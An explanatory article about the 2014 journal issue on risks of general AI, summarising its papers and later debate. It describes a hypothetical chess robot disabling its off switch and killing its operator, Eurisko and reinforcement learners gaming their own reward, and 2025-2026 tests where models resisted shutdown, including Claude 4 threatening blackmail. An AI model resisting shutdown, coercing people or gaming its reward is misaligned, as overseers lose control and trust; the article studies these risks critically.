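# The 2014 journal issue "Risks of General Artificial Intelligence", edited by Vincent Müller

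## How the issue came about and what it set out to discuss

"Risks of General Artificial Intelligence" is a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (volume 26, number 3), which Taylor & Francis published in mid-2014. Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher with posts at Oxford and at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, edited the issue. It contains an editorial and nine papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do intellectual work across most domains at human level or above, unlike a system for a single task such as playing chess. Müller (2014) notes in his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, that nearly all AI researchers at the time were working on specialised technology far removed from AGI.

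In the order of printing, the nine papers are these:

- Steve Omohundro argues that even a machine with a harmless goal, such as winning at chess, can easily become a threat.
- Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh test five famous predictions about AI and find them poor.
- Ted Goertzel argues that further progress will depend more and more on work towards general systems.
- Miles Brundage sets out the limits of machine ethics, the project of building moral principles or moral judgement into machines.
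- Roman Yampolskiy asks how to stop a machine from tampering with its own measure of success.
- Ben Goertzel describes GOLEM, a design meant to keep its first goals while it improves itself.
- Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov propose a machine that learns values from more mature agents.
- András Kornai argues that a sufficiently rational and autonomous machine will come to recognise what is moral.
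- Anders Sandberg asks what people would owe to whole brain emulations, software copies of particular scanned brains.

### The conference behind the issue

The papers came out of AGI-Impacts, a conference held at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, organised it jointly with AGI-12, the fifth annual meeting of researchers who wanted to return AI to its original aim of general intelligence. Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute, were the academic organisers. The vast majority of AGI-12's 150 or so participants stayed for the sessions on risk, which Müller took as a sign of openness. That reading may be generous, because AGI-12 attendees had free admission to AGI-Impacts, according to a notice in *News and Events*, the bulletin of Amsterdam's institute for logic (ILLC).

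The call for papers covered how to predict the impact of intelligent machines, how to make them safe and predictable, and how to keep a "non-experimental academic field" rigorous. It drew 39 submissions, of which 11 (28%) passed double-blind review. Keynotes by Omohundro and the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the number of possible contributions to 13. Nine of those arrived on time and passed a further review by Müller, who also checked them with plagiarism software. The nine include Omohundro's keynote but not Schneier's, so eight of the 11 refereed papers were published. Most submissions concerned risks, so Müller dropped "impacts" from the title.

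Organisers of the twin event, AGI-12, wrote or co-wrote three of the nine papers. Ben Goertzel chaired AGI-12, and his list of its local organisers includes Armstrong, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The issue did not include all the safety work presented that week. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports that the institute, a Californian research group on AI risk, gave its $1,000 prize for the best safety paper to Bill Hibbard for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", which is not among the nine.

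The nine papers in the 2014 issue come from AGI-Impacts, though readers can easily mistake Müller's other conference series, Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI), for their source. PT-AI first met in Thessaloniki in October 2011. The PT-AI (2011) conference page lists Bostrom as an invited speaker and, as a sponsor, the Oxford programme that later hosted AGI-Impacts. The proceedings, catalogued in dblp's *1st PT-AI 2011*, contain papers by Sandberg, Armstrong and Yampolskiy. Müller also guest-edited a 2012 issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*, which, as Müller (2012) explains in his *Introduction*, presents leading invited papers from Thessaloniki. One of them is Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will". PT-AI met again in Oxford in September 2013 and produced its own volume.

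### The terms of the debate

Bostrom's 2012 paper set out the orthogonality thesis, which later became central to the argument. It holds that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. A very capable machine might have the goal of curing diseases or of counting blades of grass. Bostrom supports this partly by arguing that humans, as social animals, evolved to care about reputation and resent free-riders, while an artificial mind need not do either. The thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people move from it to the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely, which needs its own arguments. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was still in press when Müller wrote his editorial, so contributors who disputed Bostrom's view of machine motives were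 answering the 2012 paper.

Much of the issue also assumes that a machine's goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome so that an agent can choose the action with the highest expected score. Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 for a parcel delivered on time, 4 for a late one and 0 for a lost one. The fast road has a 70% chance of on-time delivery and a 30% chance of losing the parcel, for an expected score of 7. The slow road has a 60% chance of on-time delivery and a 40% chance of late delivery, for an expected score of 7.6, so the robot takes it. The function leaves out harm to pedestrians, so endangering them doesn't lower a route's score.

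The Singularity Institute's short definition of an existential risk is a risk to the survival of the human species, as distinct from a catastrophe that kills 90% or even 99% of people. Bostrom, who coined the term, also uses it for permanent and drastic losses of humanity's potential. This wider definition matters here because Müller describes a loss of control, which people might survive.

### Müller's case for studying the risk

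Müller starts from the idea that human intelligence is nothing special in the space of possibilities, since one can easily imagine agents vastly superior to us. *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (Armstrong 2013), a Thessaloniki paper, had opened with much the same premise. Müller adds that AI and related technologies seem to be developing faster and faster, and that intelligent machines would speed up the work further by contributing to it. He quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. If it were not, humans would lose control of their own fate.

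Neither step shows that such a machine will arrive. Being able to imagine a superior agent is little evidence that anyone can build one, and for timing Müller relies on a poll of experts that he ran with Bostrom. He does not think he needs a forecast, though. He argues that just as a 3% chance of a crash would be reason enough to get off a plane, a small chance of human extinction is reason enough to do the research.

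One difficulty with the comparison is knowing what the 3% measures. In 2014 Müller wrote only of "a fairly small possibility", which could mean the chance that AGI arrives or the chance that it ends in disaster. If AGI had a 3% chance of arriving and then a one-in-ten chance of proving fatal, the chance of disaster would be 0.3%. In the reworked editorial for the book version, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) specified a 3% possibility of a disastrous outcome. The figure is an illustration either way, because nobody has a record of AGI projects comparable to airlines' crash records.

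A passenger who gets off the plane also removes all of the risk and misses a flight, whereas research removes some fraction of the risk, possibly none. The expected gain from research is the probability of disaster, times the fraction that research removes, times what is at stake. If the probability is 3%, research removes one hundredth of the danger, and the seven billion people alive in 2014 are at stake, the expected gain is about two million lives, which would justify a good deal of philosophical work. So the comparison supports research unless the fraction is close to zero, and Müller's doubts about rigour give some reason to fear that it is.

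It gives much weaker support to anyone who wants to halt AI altogether. Müller added in 2016 that the outcome of superintelligence looks likely to be either extremely bad or extremely good. The possible benefit could be a reason to accept the risk, just as a patient flying to life-saving surgery might well stay on the plane.

Comparing the danger to that of a single flight may also understate it. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considers a future in which every AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, and points out that the chance of survival then falls exponentially with the number of projects. If each project carries an independent 3% risk, humanity's chance of surviving n projects is 0.97 to the power n, which is about 74% for ten projects and slightly less than half for twenty-three.

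### Müller's doubts

After making the case, Müller spends much of his last two pages casting doubt on it. People hope to handle a superintelligence by making it friendly, by controlling or "boxing" it, or by trusting that anything so intelligent would already be good. He objects that all three approaches assume an agent with goals, rather like us. He suggests that a superintelligence might have no individuality or goals. He cites the classic AI critics Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, along with later work on embodied cognition, as reasons to think AI is unlikely to develop toward full agency.

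Müller also asks whether it is consistent to suppose that something could have goals, as opposed to "just a technical 'utility function'", without being capable of pain and pleasure. If it could not, then any machine with goals is also a moral patient, a being that can be wronged and whose interests count. The question is serious for ethics, but it gives little reason to feel reassured about safety. A machine that picks actions by their expected score will pursue a high score whether or not it feels anything, and an argument that it is dangerous based only on its behaviour does not require it to have goals in Müller's richer sense.

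His complaint about the word "intelligent" is more fundamental. He writes that intelligence is surely not a property with a one-dimensional metric, so we learn little about a machine by calling it intelligent. Yet the argument from acceleration seems to require such a metric, since something has to rise past the human level. Müller conceded this in 2016, when he added the condition that one thinks of intelligence "as a quantifiable unit".

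He later built an argument on this unease. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the standard case to two premises: that AI may reach superintelligent levels at which humans lose control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They contend that the first premise requires general intelligence and the second only instrumental intelligence, roughly skill at reaching given ends, so the two do not combine into a valid argument. If both premises use the same notion of intelligence, at least one of them is false. Müller and Cannon still allow that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage. Their objection depends largely on whether a generally intelligent machine that could examine its goals would also change them. It might keep them, in which case the two premises would be compatible.

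Müller also worried in 2014 that the contributors were speculating about something they knew very little about, and that existing AI was not specific enough to narrow the possibilities. He thought even detailed knowledge of a general AI might not make it predictable if it turned out to be far more intelligent than the people studying it. He saw a danger that the work would resemble "theological speculation" more than science or analytic philosophy, but defended it on the ground that cautious progress is better than nothing.

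He was harsher about the word "singularity", a common name for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. None of the nine papers uses it to describe the future of AI, and only one submission had it in its title or subtitle. Müller called it "pretty much discredited in academic circles", though he made an exception for the philosopher David Chalmers and the debate he started. Only three years earlier, after the Thessaloniki meeting, Müller (2011), in *Report for "The Reasoner"*, had seen "a move towards respectability" for discussion of the singularity. The Singularity Institute's change of name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he mentions in 2014, is weak evidence that the word was discredited. The institute gave a commercial reason for the change, saying it had sold its Singularity Summit conference to a separate organisation, Singularity University, and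 agreed to take a new name to reduce brand confusion.

### Reception and the 2016 book

Müller counted about 20,000 downloads of the issue's papers from the journal's site in the first year, and three of the journal's five most downloaded papers were from the issue. Most of the views went to one paper. Taylor & Francis's contents page, *Special Issue* (2014), in a copy with figures up to 9 June 2015, lists 17,559 views for Omohundro's paper, 82% of the total for the nine. Sandberg's had 2,020, and the other seven had 1,777 in total, including 52 for Ben Goertzel's.

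Because of those numbers, the publishers proposed a book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in 2016 with the nine papers and two new chapters. By then *Superintelligence* was out and Stephen Hawking had publicly warned about AI. Müller saw a divide opening between an "existential risks" side, which passed over the old questions about consciousness and meaning, and a "normal ethics" side. He thought each could learn from the other, and the two new chapters came from opposite sides of this divide.

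Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford, assumes that a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from ordinary AI to superintelligence, would be dangerous and asks how to end that danger. He argues that any strategy must still work if governments get involved and must allow for projects that cannot or will not put robust controls in place. He identifies four kinds of strategy that could plausibly work: international coordination, a sovereign AI, a project empowered by AI, or some other decisive technological advantage.

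Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, denied that superintelligence was coming. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, gives three reasons why computation cannot reproduce the human mind:

- **Consciousness.** If running a program were enough to produce experience, then a rock would have experiences too, because one can map the program's sequence of states, over a finite run on a fixed input, onto the changing states of any open physical system. Bishop finds that absurd and rejects the premise.
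- **Understanding.** He borrows Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols and understands none of it.
- **Mathematical insight.** Any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that it is true, so that their insight is not computation.

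Even if the first two arguments are sound, they do not limit what a machine can do. The man in the room, for example, still gives the right answers. The third does concern ability, but people can see that the unprovable statement is true only if they already know the system is consistent, and they generally do not know this about a complicated system. A machine also does not have to find a proof the way a mathematician would. Bishop responds more directly to the fear of a takeover by arguing that a robot without understanding cannot form its own goals, and so would subjugate people only if someone programmed it to. Omohundro disputes this claim in his paper.

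Bishop writes that current AI systems already pose "a real 'existential threat'" through what he calls artificial stupidity, so Müller is not quite right to introduce him as someone who sees no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI. One of Bishop's examples is a pair of pricing programs that in 2011 bid a biology book on Amazon up to $23,698,655.93. Another is the armed sentry robots that South Korea had installed along its border with the North, where a similar spiral between two automated forces could end in a nuclear exchange.

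## Whether a harmless goal makes a machine dangerous

Omohundro (2013), in the preprint of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, the first paper in the issue, builds his warning about harmless goals from four claims:

1. Military and economic competition rewards machines that act without waiting for a human.
2. Designers will want those machines to act approximately rationally, which means choosing the action with the highest expected utility.
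3. A machine that chooses in this way acquires rational drives, Omohundro's name for subgoals, such as self-protection and gaining resources, that help with almost any final goal.
4. These drives lead the machine to harm people unless its designers build in something to counter them.

Omohundro had already argued for the drives in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). There he started from machines that improve themselves and argued that they would come to express their own goals as utility functions. In the 2014 paper, designers do much of that work instead. This makes the argument easier to accept, because it depends only on engineers wanting their product to perform well.

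### Why designers would build a maximiser

The pressure to make machines autonomous comes mainly from speed. If a human has to approve each new action, the machine is held to human reaction times, which is a serious handicap in high-frequency trading or missile defence. Cost adds to the pressure, because a program that runs a web business by itself is cheaper to copy than a business that needs staff. Omohundro expects arms races in both commerce and war, in the series of excerpts that ends with *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013).

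In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), Omohundro uses Israel's Iron Dome missile defence to explain what designers will want. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The controller therefore has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of preventing it. If a rocket has a 1% chance of doing $5 million of damage, the expected harm is $50,000 and the interception isn't worth $100,000. Economists have shown that an agent whose choices can't be represented by a utility function must sometimes behave inconsistently, and designers won't want that where lives are at stake.

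The general rule covers a machine that receives an input S and takes an action A at each of N time steps. U is the utility of a whole sequence of inputs, and P is the probability of that sequence given the machine's actions. The rational action at time t is:

```
A_t = argmax  Σ  U(S_1, …, S_N) · P(S_1, …, S_N | A_1, …, A_N)
```

The sum covers every possible sequence of future inputs, and the rule assumes that the machine will also choose its later actions rationally. The machine calculates the expected utility of each possible action, as the delivery robot did for its two roads, and takes the action with the highest. Because U scores inputs rather than the state of the world, a machine might also score well by feeding itself false inputs, a form of the wireheading problem that Yampolskiy's paper addresses.

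Following the rule exactly takes far too much computation to be practical. With S possible inputs and A possible actions at each of N steps, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N·S^N·A^N operations. If N, S and A are each 10, that is 10^21 operations, which would take a computer doing a billion operations a second about 32,000 years.

Omohundro also considers machines that approximate the rule as well as their computing power allows. The weakest only react to stimuli, while more powerful ones can also learn, remember, deliberate and eventually improve themselves. He finds that sufficiently powerful machines show all the drives even though they fall short of the ideal. This is plausible, because a machine doesn't need to examine 10^21 possibilities to work out that it can't win games while unplugged. His claim that weaker machines will be driven to gain resources until they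 can act on their motives is less convincing, because a machine that only reacts to stimuli doesn't plan and so cannot see what extra resources would bring. Any push towards greater power has to come from the people who build the next version.

### The chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose the robot will win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but there is a 50% chance that a roboticist will unplug it before the next game. It could disable its off switch, which would take as much time as winning 20 games and cut that chance to 10%.

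| What the robot does | Chance it stays on | Wins if it stays on | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Disables the switch | 90% | 980 | 882 |

The robot disables the switch because doing so has the higher utility, 882 against 500. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike the roboticist. If the roboticist keeps trying to switch it off, the same reasoning can favour killing the roboticist, because the utility function includes no penalty for murder.

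The robot's choice depends on the numbers. If the chance of unplugging is only 1%, leaving the switch alone gives 990 expected wins and disabling it gives at most 980. If the chance is 50%, but the robot's attempt to disable the switch works only half the time and the roboticist scraps the robot when it fails, trying gives only 441 expected wins (half of 882). This clumsy robot also leaves the switch alone, but it looks safe only because it is bad at disabling it. Designers could subtract 400 points for tampering with the switch, which would lower the competent robot's score for tampering to 482. But the penalty doesn't cover other ways of staying on, such as persuading the roboticist to go home.

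The other drives follow the same way. More computing power and money for chess tutors would help the robot win, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. It might spread copies of itself so that no single accident could end its play. Omohundro allows exceptions, such as a machine that accepts a partial change to its goals because the alternative is destruction. He describes drives as tendencies "which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them", so a utility function that gave weight to people's interests could counter them.

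This argument assumes a machine with general capability and a broad picture of the world, as well as a simple goal. An ordinary chess program models only the board and chooses among legal moves, so it can become far better than any human at chess without ever being able to plan an attack on its power supply.

### Building safe machines in stages

Omohundro's remedy, the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, is modeled on how builders make stone arches. A half-built arch is unstable, so they lay the stones over a wooden form and remove it once the arch can stand. Omohundro wants the first autonomous machines to be limited, with mathematical proofs of their limits. They would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down under specified conditions and improve themselves only in ways that preserve these constraints. People would use them to model human values and forms of government,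 and to construct safety proofs for more powerful and less limited successors, which would in turn help with the next stage.

Omohundro warns that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on". In one of his examples, researchers showed that a program could use traces left in the processor's cache to extract an encryption key from an apparently separate virtual machine on the same computer. A valid proof that the two machines exchange no messages could still leave out the cache. A cosmic ray can also flip a bit of memory, so the most anyone can prove about a physical machine is that it is unlikely to fail. A machine with a motive to escape would look for the places where the model is wrong. He therefore wants a utility function that makes the machine "want" to obey its constraints, in addition to the external proof.

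Competition is probably a greater problem for the strategy. If rivals gain from speed, a developer who stops to prove each stage safe falls behind one who does not. Omohundro accepts that safe systems need more resources than harmful ones to keep up with them. He also says that someone will have to detect harmful systems early, which suggests pervasive surveillance, though he hopes that intelligent systems could restrict it to precisely specified dangers. The strategy therefore depends on enforcement as well as mathematics, and he gives much less detail about who would enforce it.

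### A test from inside the issue

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examine Omohundro's 2008 argument along with four other predictions. They sort predictions into four types: timelines and outcomes, if-then scenarios, plans that supposedly lead to a goal, and statements about problems or about the field as a whole. They also list six kinds of support for predictions: causal models, non-causal models such as extrapolated trends, comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

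| Prediction | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth conference proposal, 1955 | Ten people could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in a summer | Very credible at the time, and very wrong |
| Hubert Dreyfus, 1965 | AI would run into deep difficulties and might be near its limit | Right about many of the difficulties, wrong about the limit |
| John Searle, 1980 | Running a program does not amount to understanding | No direct forecast; of three predictions drawn from the paper, two came true and one was too early to judge |
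| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Many specific forecasts for 2009 | 42% correct, which is impressive for such specific claims, but his self-assessment was poor |
| Omohundro, 2008 | General AI systems will develop drives | Nearly certain that they could; that they very probably would needs further assumptions |

The Kurzweil score comes from nine volunteers who made 531 assessments of 172 statements by the futurist. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. An investigation that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues call his actual performance impressive, but that is hard to judge without a score for a typical forecaster making equally specific claims.

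In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller summarises the result of the five tests as "poor, especially the optimistic ones", and he repeated this in 2016. The summary fits Dartmouth but is unfair to the other four. Dreyfus was prescient, and Kurzweil, surely an optimist, did better than Armstrong and colleagues expected. Armstrong and colleagues use the word "poor" for expert judgement about when AI will arrive. Müller's summary is easier to defend if he means overconfidence, which they found in all the predictors.

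The evidence on dates comes from 257 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Excluding dates after 2100, the estimates had a standard deviation of 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts, and they showed no sign of converging. More than a third predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later, and forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern.

Armstrong and colleagues discuss Omohundro's argument and ask why a machine would turn itself into a utility maximiser. The usual reason is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up poorer with the same drink. But humans have inconsistent preferences and rarely lose money this way repeatedly. A machine might also have reason not to become a maximiser, since it could permanently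 lose any value it failed to write into its utility function. The 2014 version of Omohundro's argument largely avoids this difficulty because the designers supply the utility function at the start.

Armstrong and colleagues point out a limit to Omohundro's argument. Any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function if the function is complicated enough, so calling a machine a maximiser predicts nothing until one says what it values. Omohundro's conclusions hold if the machine's goals are fairly simple and leave out most of what people care about, which Armstrong and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption, but still an assumption. They suggest treating his argument as an idealised model, like supply and demand curves in economics, that designers can use to explain how their own machine would differ.

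### The forecasts since 2014

Omohundro expected "very powerful autonomous systems within the next decade or so". He based this on competition and growing computing power, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware matching the human brain would soon be cheap. By 2026, software agents were carrying out programming tasks on their own, so the forecast, read modestly, came true on time or slightly late. It can't be judged more strictly because he did not say how powerful the systems would be.

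Ted Goertzel compared six applications of AI: heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer-based trading, self-driving cars, surveillance and medicine. According to the abstract in Lifeboat Foundation's *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, he concluded that the next period would require merging "narrow" and "strong" AI as programmers moved from single-purpose tools to agents that can act independently in complex environments. He expected AI to depend increasingly on work towards general systems for at least a decade and more likely for 25 years. That direction looks right in 2026, when programmers use the same general language models for many kinds of specialised work. But six chosen cases could hardly have established it, and "increasingly" is too vague to judge the forecast precisely.

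In Müller and Bostrom's poll, technical experts put the chance that machines surpassing humans in nearly all respects would arrive by 2050 at over 50%. Twelve years later, forecasts for a somewhat similar milestone gave about the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an exceptional record, answered 2047. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a less demanding milestone, "Minimal AGI", a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg (2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. A date of 2050 should not be relied on too heavily, because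 it is 24 years from 2026, inside the range that forecasters have favoured since the 1950s.

### Whether real systems behave like the robot

Müller doubted that a superintelligence would have goals at all. A more ordinary objection is that nobody writes a utility function into a language model. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's reasoning into mathematical form. Its model divides the universe into regions and gives an agent a utility for the state of each one. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. The agent also has a pool of resources, which determine what it can do in every region.

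Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips in one region and is indifferent to another, where people live. Solar panels in the people's region would take 5 units of energy to build and later return 8, and the agent has 5 units to spare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch", and they prove that adding it never lowers the agent's utility. If the 3 extra units make more paperclips possible, the agent does strictly better by building the panels. So indifference to people gives the agent no reason to leave them alone. The model also implies that powerful machines will trade only as long as they gain more from it than from taking what they want by force.

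The proof makes Omohundro's third claim more precise but doesn't meet the objection, because it assumes an agent that always picks the best feasible strategy. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also points out that staying switched on may help with one of a machine's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so one has to know all its goals and how much weight each has. Thorstad adds that an argument for existential risk has to cover situations in which the machine's actions would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, which gives machines with those goals a reason to avoid it.

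Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about actual behaviour. In a fictional scenario that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to expose a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Thorstad also reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who found that three of thirteen leading models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when it would have interrupted their task. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested instead that the instructions were unclear. When they clarified the instructions, the three leading models they tested stopped resisting entirely. This is what one would expect if the models had been confused, whereas the chess robot would disable its switch even if it understood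 the instructions.

Newer models mostly stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven and found that they failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the kind of work. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. These models could check that a request came from their operator. Without the check, on the same kind of work, Qwen's rate was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. A chess robot that resisted shutdown so it could keep winning games would resist whoever gave the order, so the check would make no difference to it. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be caution about forged requests. Qwen and Fable 5 were also the hardest to stop with a forged request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely refused a genuine one, obeyed 26 of 32 forgeries. Clearer instructions could also explain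 part of the difference, because the models with the check were told explicitly how to stop.

Caution doesn't explain every refusal. In tests built from real software developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some responses gave unfinished work as the reason, much like the robot's reasoning. But Biyani and colleagues point out that a stated reason does not establish a model's motivation, and a model trained to finish tasks might carry on without considering its own survival. The clumsy chess robot also left its switch alone, so the low overall rates are only modest reassurance about more capable machines.

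## Four proposals for keeping a machine's goals safe

Omohundro expects a rational machine to protect its utility function, because a chess robot whose goal changed would win fewer games. This tendency would help designers who had managed to give the machine a good goal. Yampolskiy doubts that designers could rely on it, and three other papers in the issue propose their own safeguards.

### Whether a machine would cheat itself

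A machine wireheads when it raises its own reward signal or utility reading directly, without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy compares this to printing counterfeit money. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the reward centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed a lever to stimulate themselves and ignored food and water until they died.

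His two historical examples both come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. One rule searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so it got credit for almost everything that went well. On another occasion Eurisko changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing all night. Lenat's solution was to put the scoring code where Eurisko couldn't modify it. Yampolskiy thinks this would work for early machines, but that a superintelligent one would break through the barrier or get someone else to do it. He finds weaknesses in the other remedies too:

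| Remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Reset the reward function after a short time | The machine can make one temporary change after another |
| Make the machine indifferent to changes in its reward function | It can get round this indirectly or through a third party |
| Let machines compete, so that those that wirehead fall behind | A single dominant superintelligence has no competitors |
| Let the machine learn its utility function from what it observes | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
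| Tie the goal to the state of the world instead of a proxy for it | It isn't obvious how to do this |

Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a rational machine needs no such remedy. A chess machine that keeps a counter of the games it has won could raise the counter without winning. But if it represents chess and winning correctly, it will predict that a version of itself that does this would not win more games than it does now. It evaluates the change by its present utility function and therefore rejects it.

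Yampolskiy accepts that a machine should judge changes this way, but disputes that it can predict their consequences well enough. If a machine judged changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy and made trillions of decisions a second, he argues, it would go wrong as soon as someone turned it on.

This treats every decision as a decision about self-modification. At 99% accuracy, a machine that changes itself ten times has a 90% chance of making no mistake, and it can avoid the risk by leaving its utility function alone. But changes to other parts of its code might alter its goals by accident. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million such changes safely, it could make only about one error per 100 million changes. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard points out that an agent with a poor model of the world has simpler problems than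 wireheading. If it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself. Still, a machine that survives an ordinary mistake can try to correct it, but it would have no reason to reverse a change to its goal.

Omohundro's argument also requires the goal to be about games of chess, not the counter. Yampolskiy says simple reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error to collect reward, don't meet this condition and do wirehead. A machine that values only the reading on the counter succeeds by raising it. So Omohundro and Yampolskiy disagree only about more advanced machines, whose goals refer to the world.

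Even a machine that predicts perfectly might choose to change its goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that it could gain by doing so when it bargains, makes promises or faces blackmail, if others can see at least part of its utility function. For example, a chess robot that visibly came to care about a partner's interests might get more computers from that partner, and so win more games than it would with its old goal. Omohundro had allowed for such exceptions, but they make goal protection less useful as a safety guarantee, because a designer would have to know what bargains the machine will be offered.

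### GOLEM

Ben Goertzel had been working on a slower way of losing a goal. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008) he describes "goal drift", in which a machine keeps revising its own code until the unintended effects leave it with different goals. His design in the 2014 issue, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, is meant to prevent this while allowing the machine to become far more intelligent. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, calls it a meta-architecture because it can be wrapped around many different AGI systems. In outline, it divides the work of self-improvement like this:

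- A search program proposes new code for the system.
- A probability estimator, which is a powerful but narrow AI, predicts what would happen if the system ran that code.
- A testing program scores the predicted results against the original goal, and the new code replaces the old only if it does better.
- The goal, the testing program and the overall structure stay fixed, while the rest of the system can change.

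Suppose the current code is expected to win 500 chess games. One proposal would win 600, and another would win none but set the counter to a million. The tester scores proposals by the number of games won, so it accepts the first and gives the second a zero. This turns Omohundro's reasoning about the counter into a compulsory check.

The check depends on accurate predictions, so Yampolskiy's worry applies here too. Searching through many proposals makes the problem worse. If 10,000 proposals are all equally good and the estimator makes random errors, the one with the highest score will be the one it has overrated most. A more powerful search program will also be better at finding code that exploits the estimator's mistakes.

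Goertzel offers an "informal but careful argument", not a proof, that GOLEM "may be capable" of keeping its initial goals. He hopes the machine would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive", which would depend on the initial goals being good as well as on the machine keeping them. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) was still working towards a formally sound approach. By then he also accepted controlled change in a machine's goals as an alternative to keeping them stable.

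### Learning values from mature agents

Preserving a machine's initial goal doesn't help if the goal was badly chosen. In one of Yampolskiy's examples, a machine ordered to make everyone happy can trivially satisfy the order by killing everyone. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that nobody can write a safe reward function in advance, and that the machine has to learn what to value.

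Potapov and Rodionov start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Even if people supplied it with the right rewards, it could seize the reward channel or force them to send high values. So Potapov and Rodionov use rewards only to start the learning. The machine works out which states of the world its teachers were rewarding, and from then on pursues those states. As its picture of the world becomes richer, people can teach it more abstract values by building on the ones it has, much as they do with children.

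Potapov and Rodionov argue that an infant machine can't make dangerous plans because it lacks the concepts to form them. This is reasonable as long as its values develop as quickly as its abilities. A machine that learned chemistry much faster than ethics could make dangerous plans before it had the values to reject them. They admit that they can't prove their method safe.

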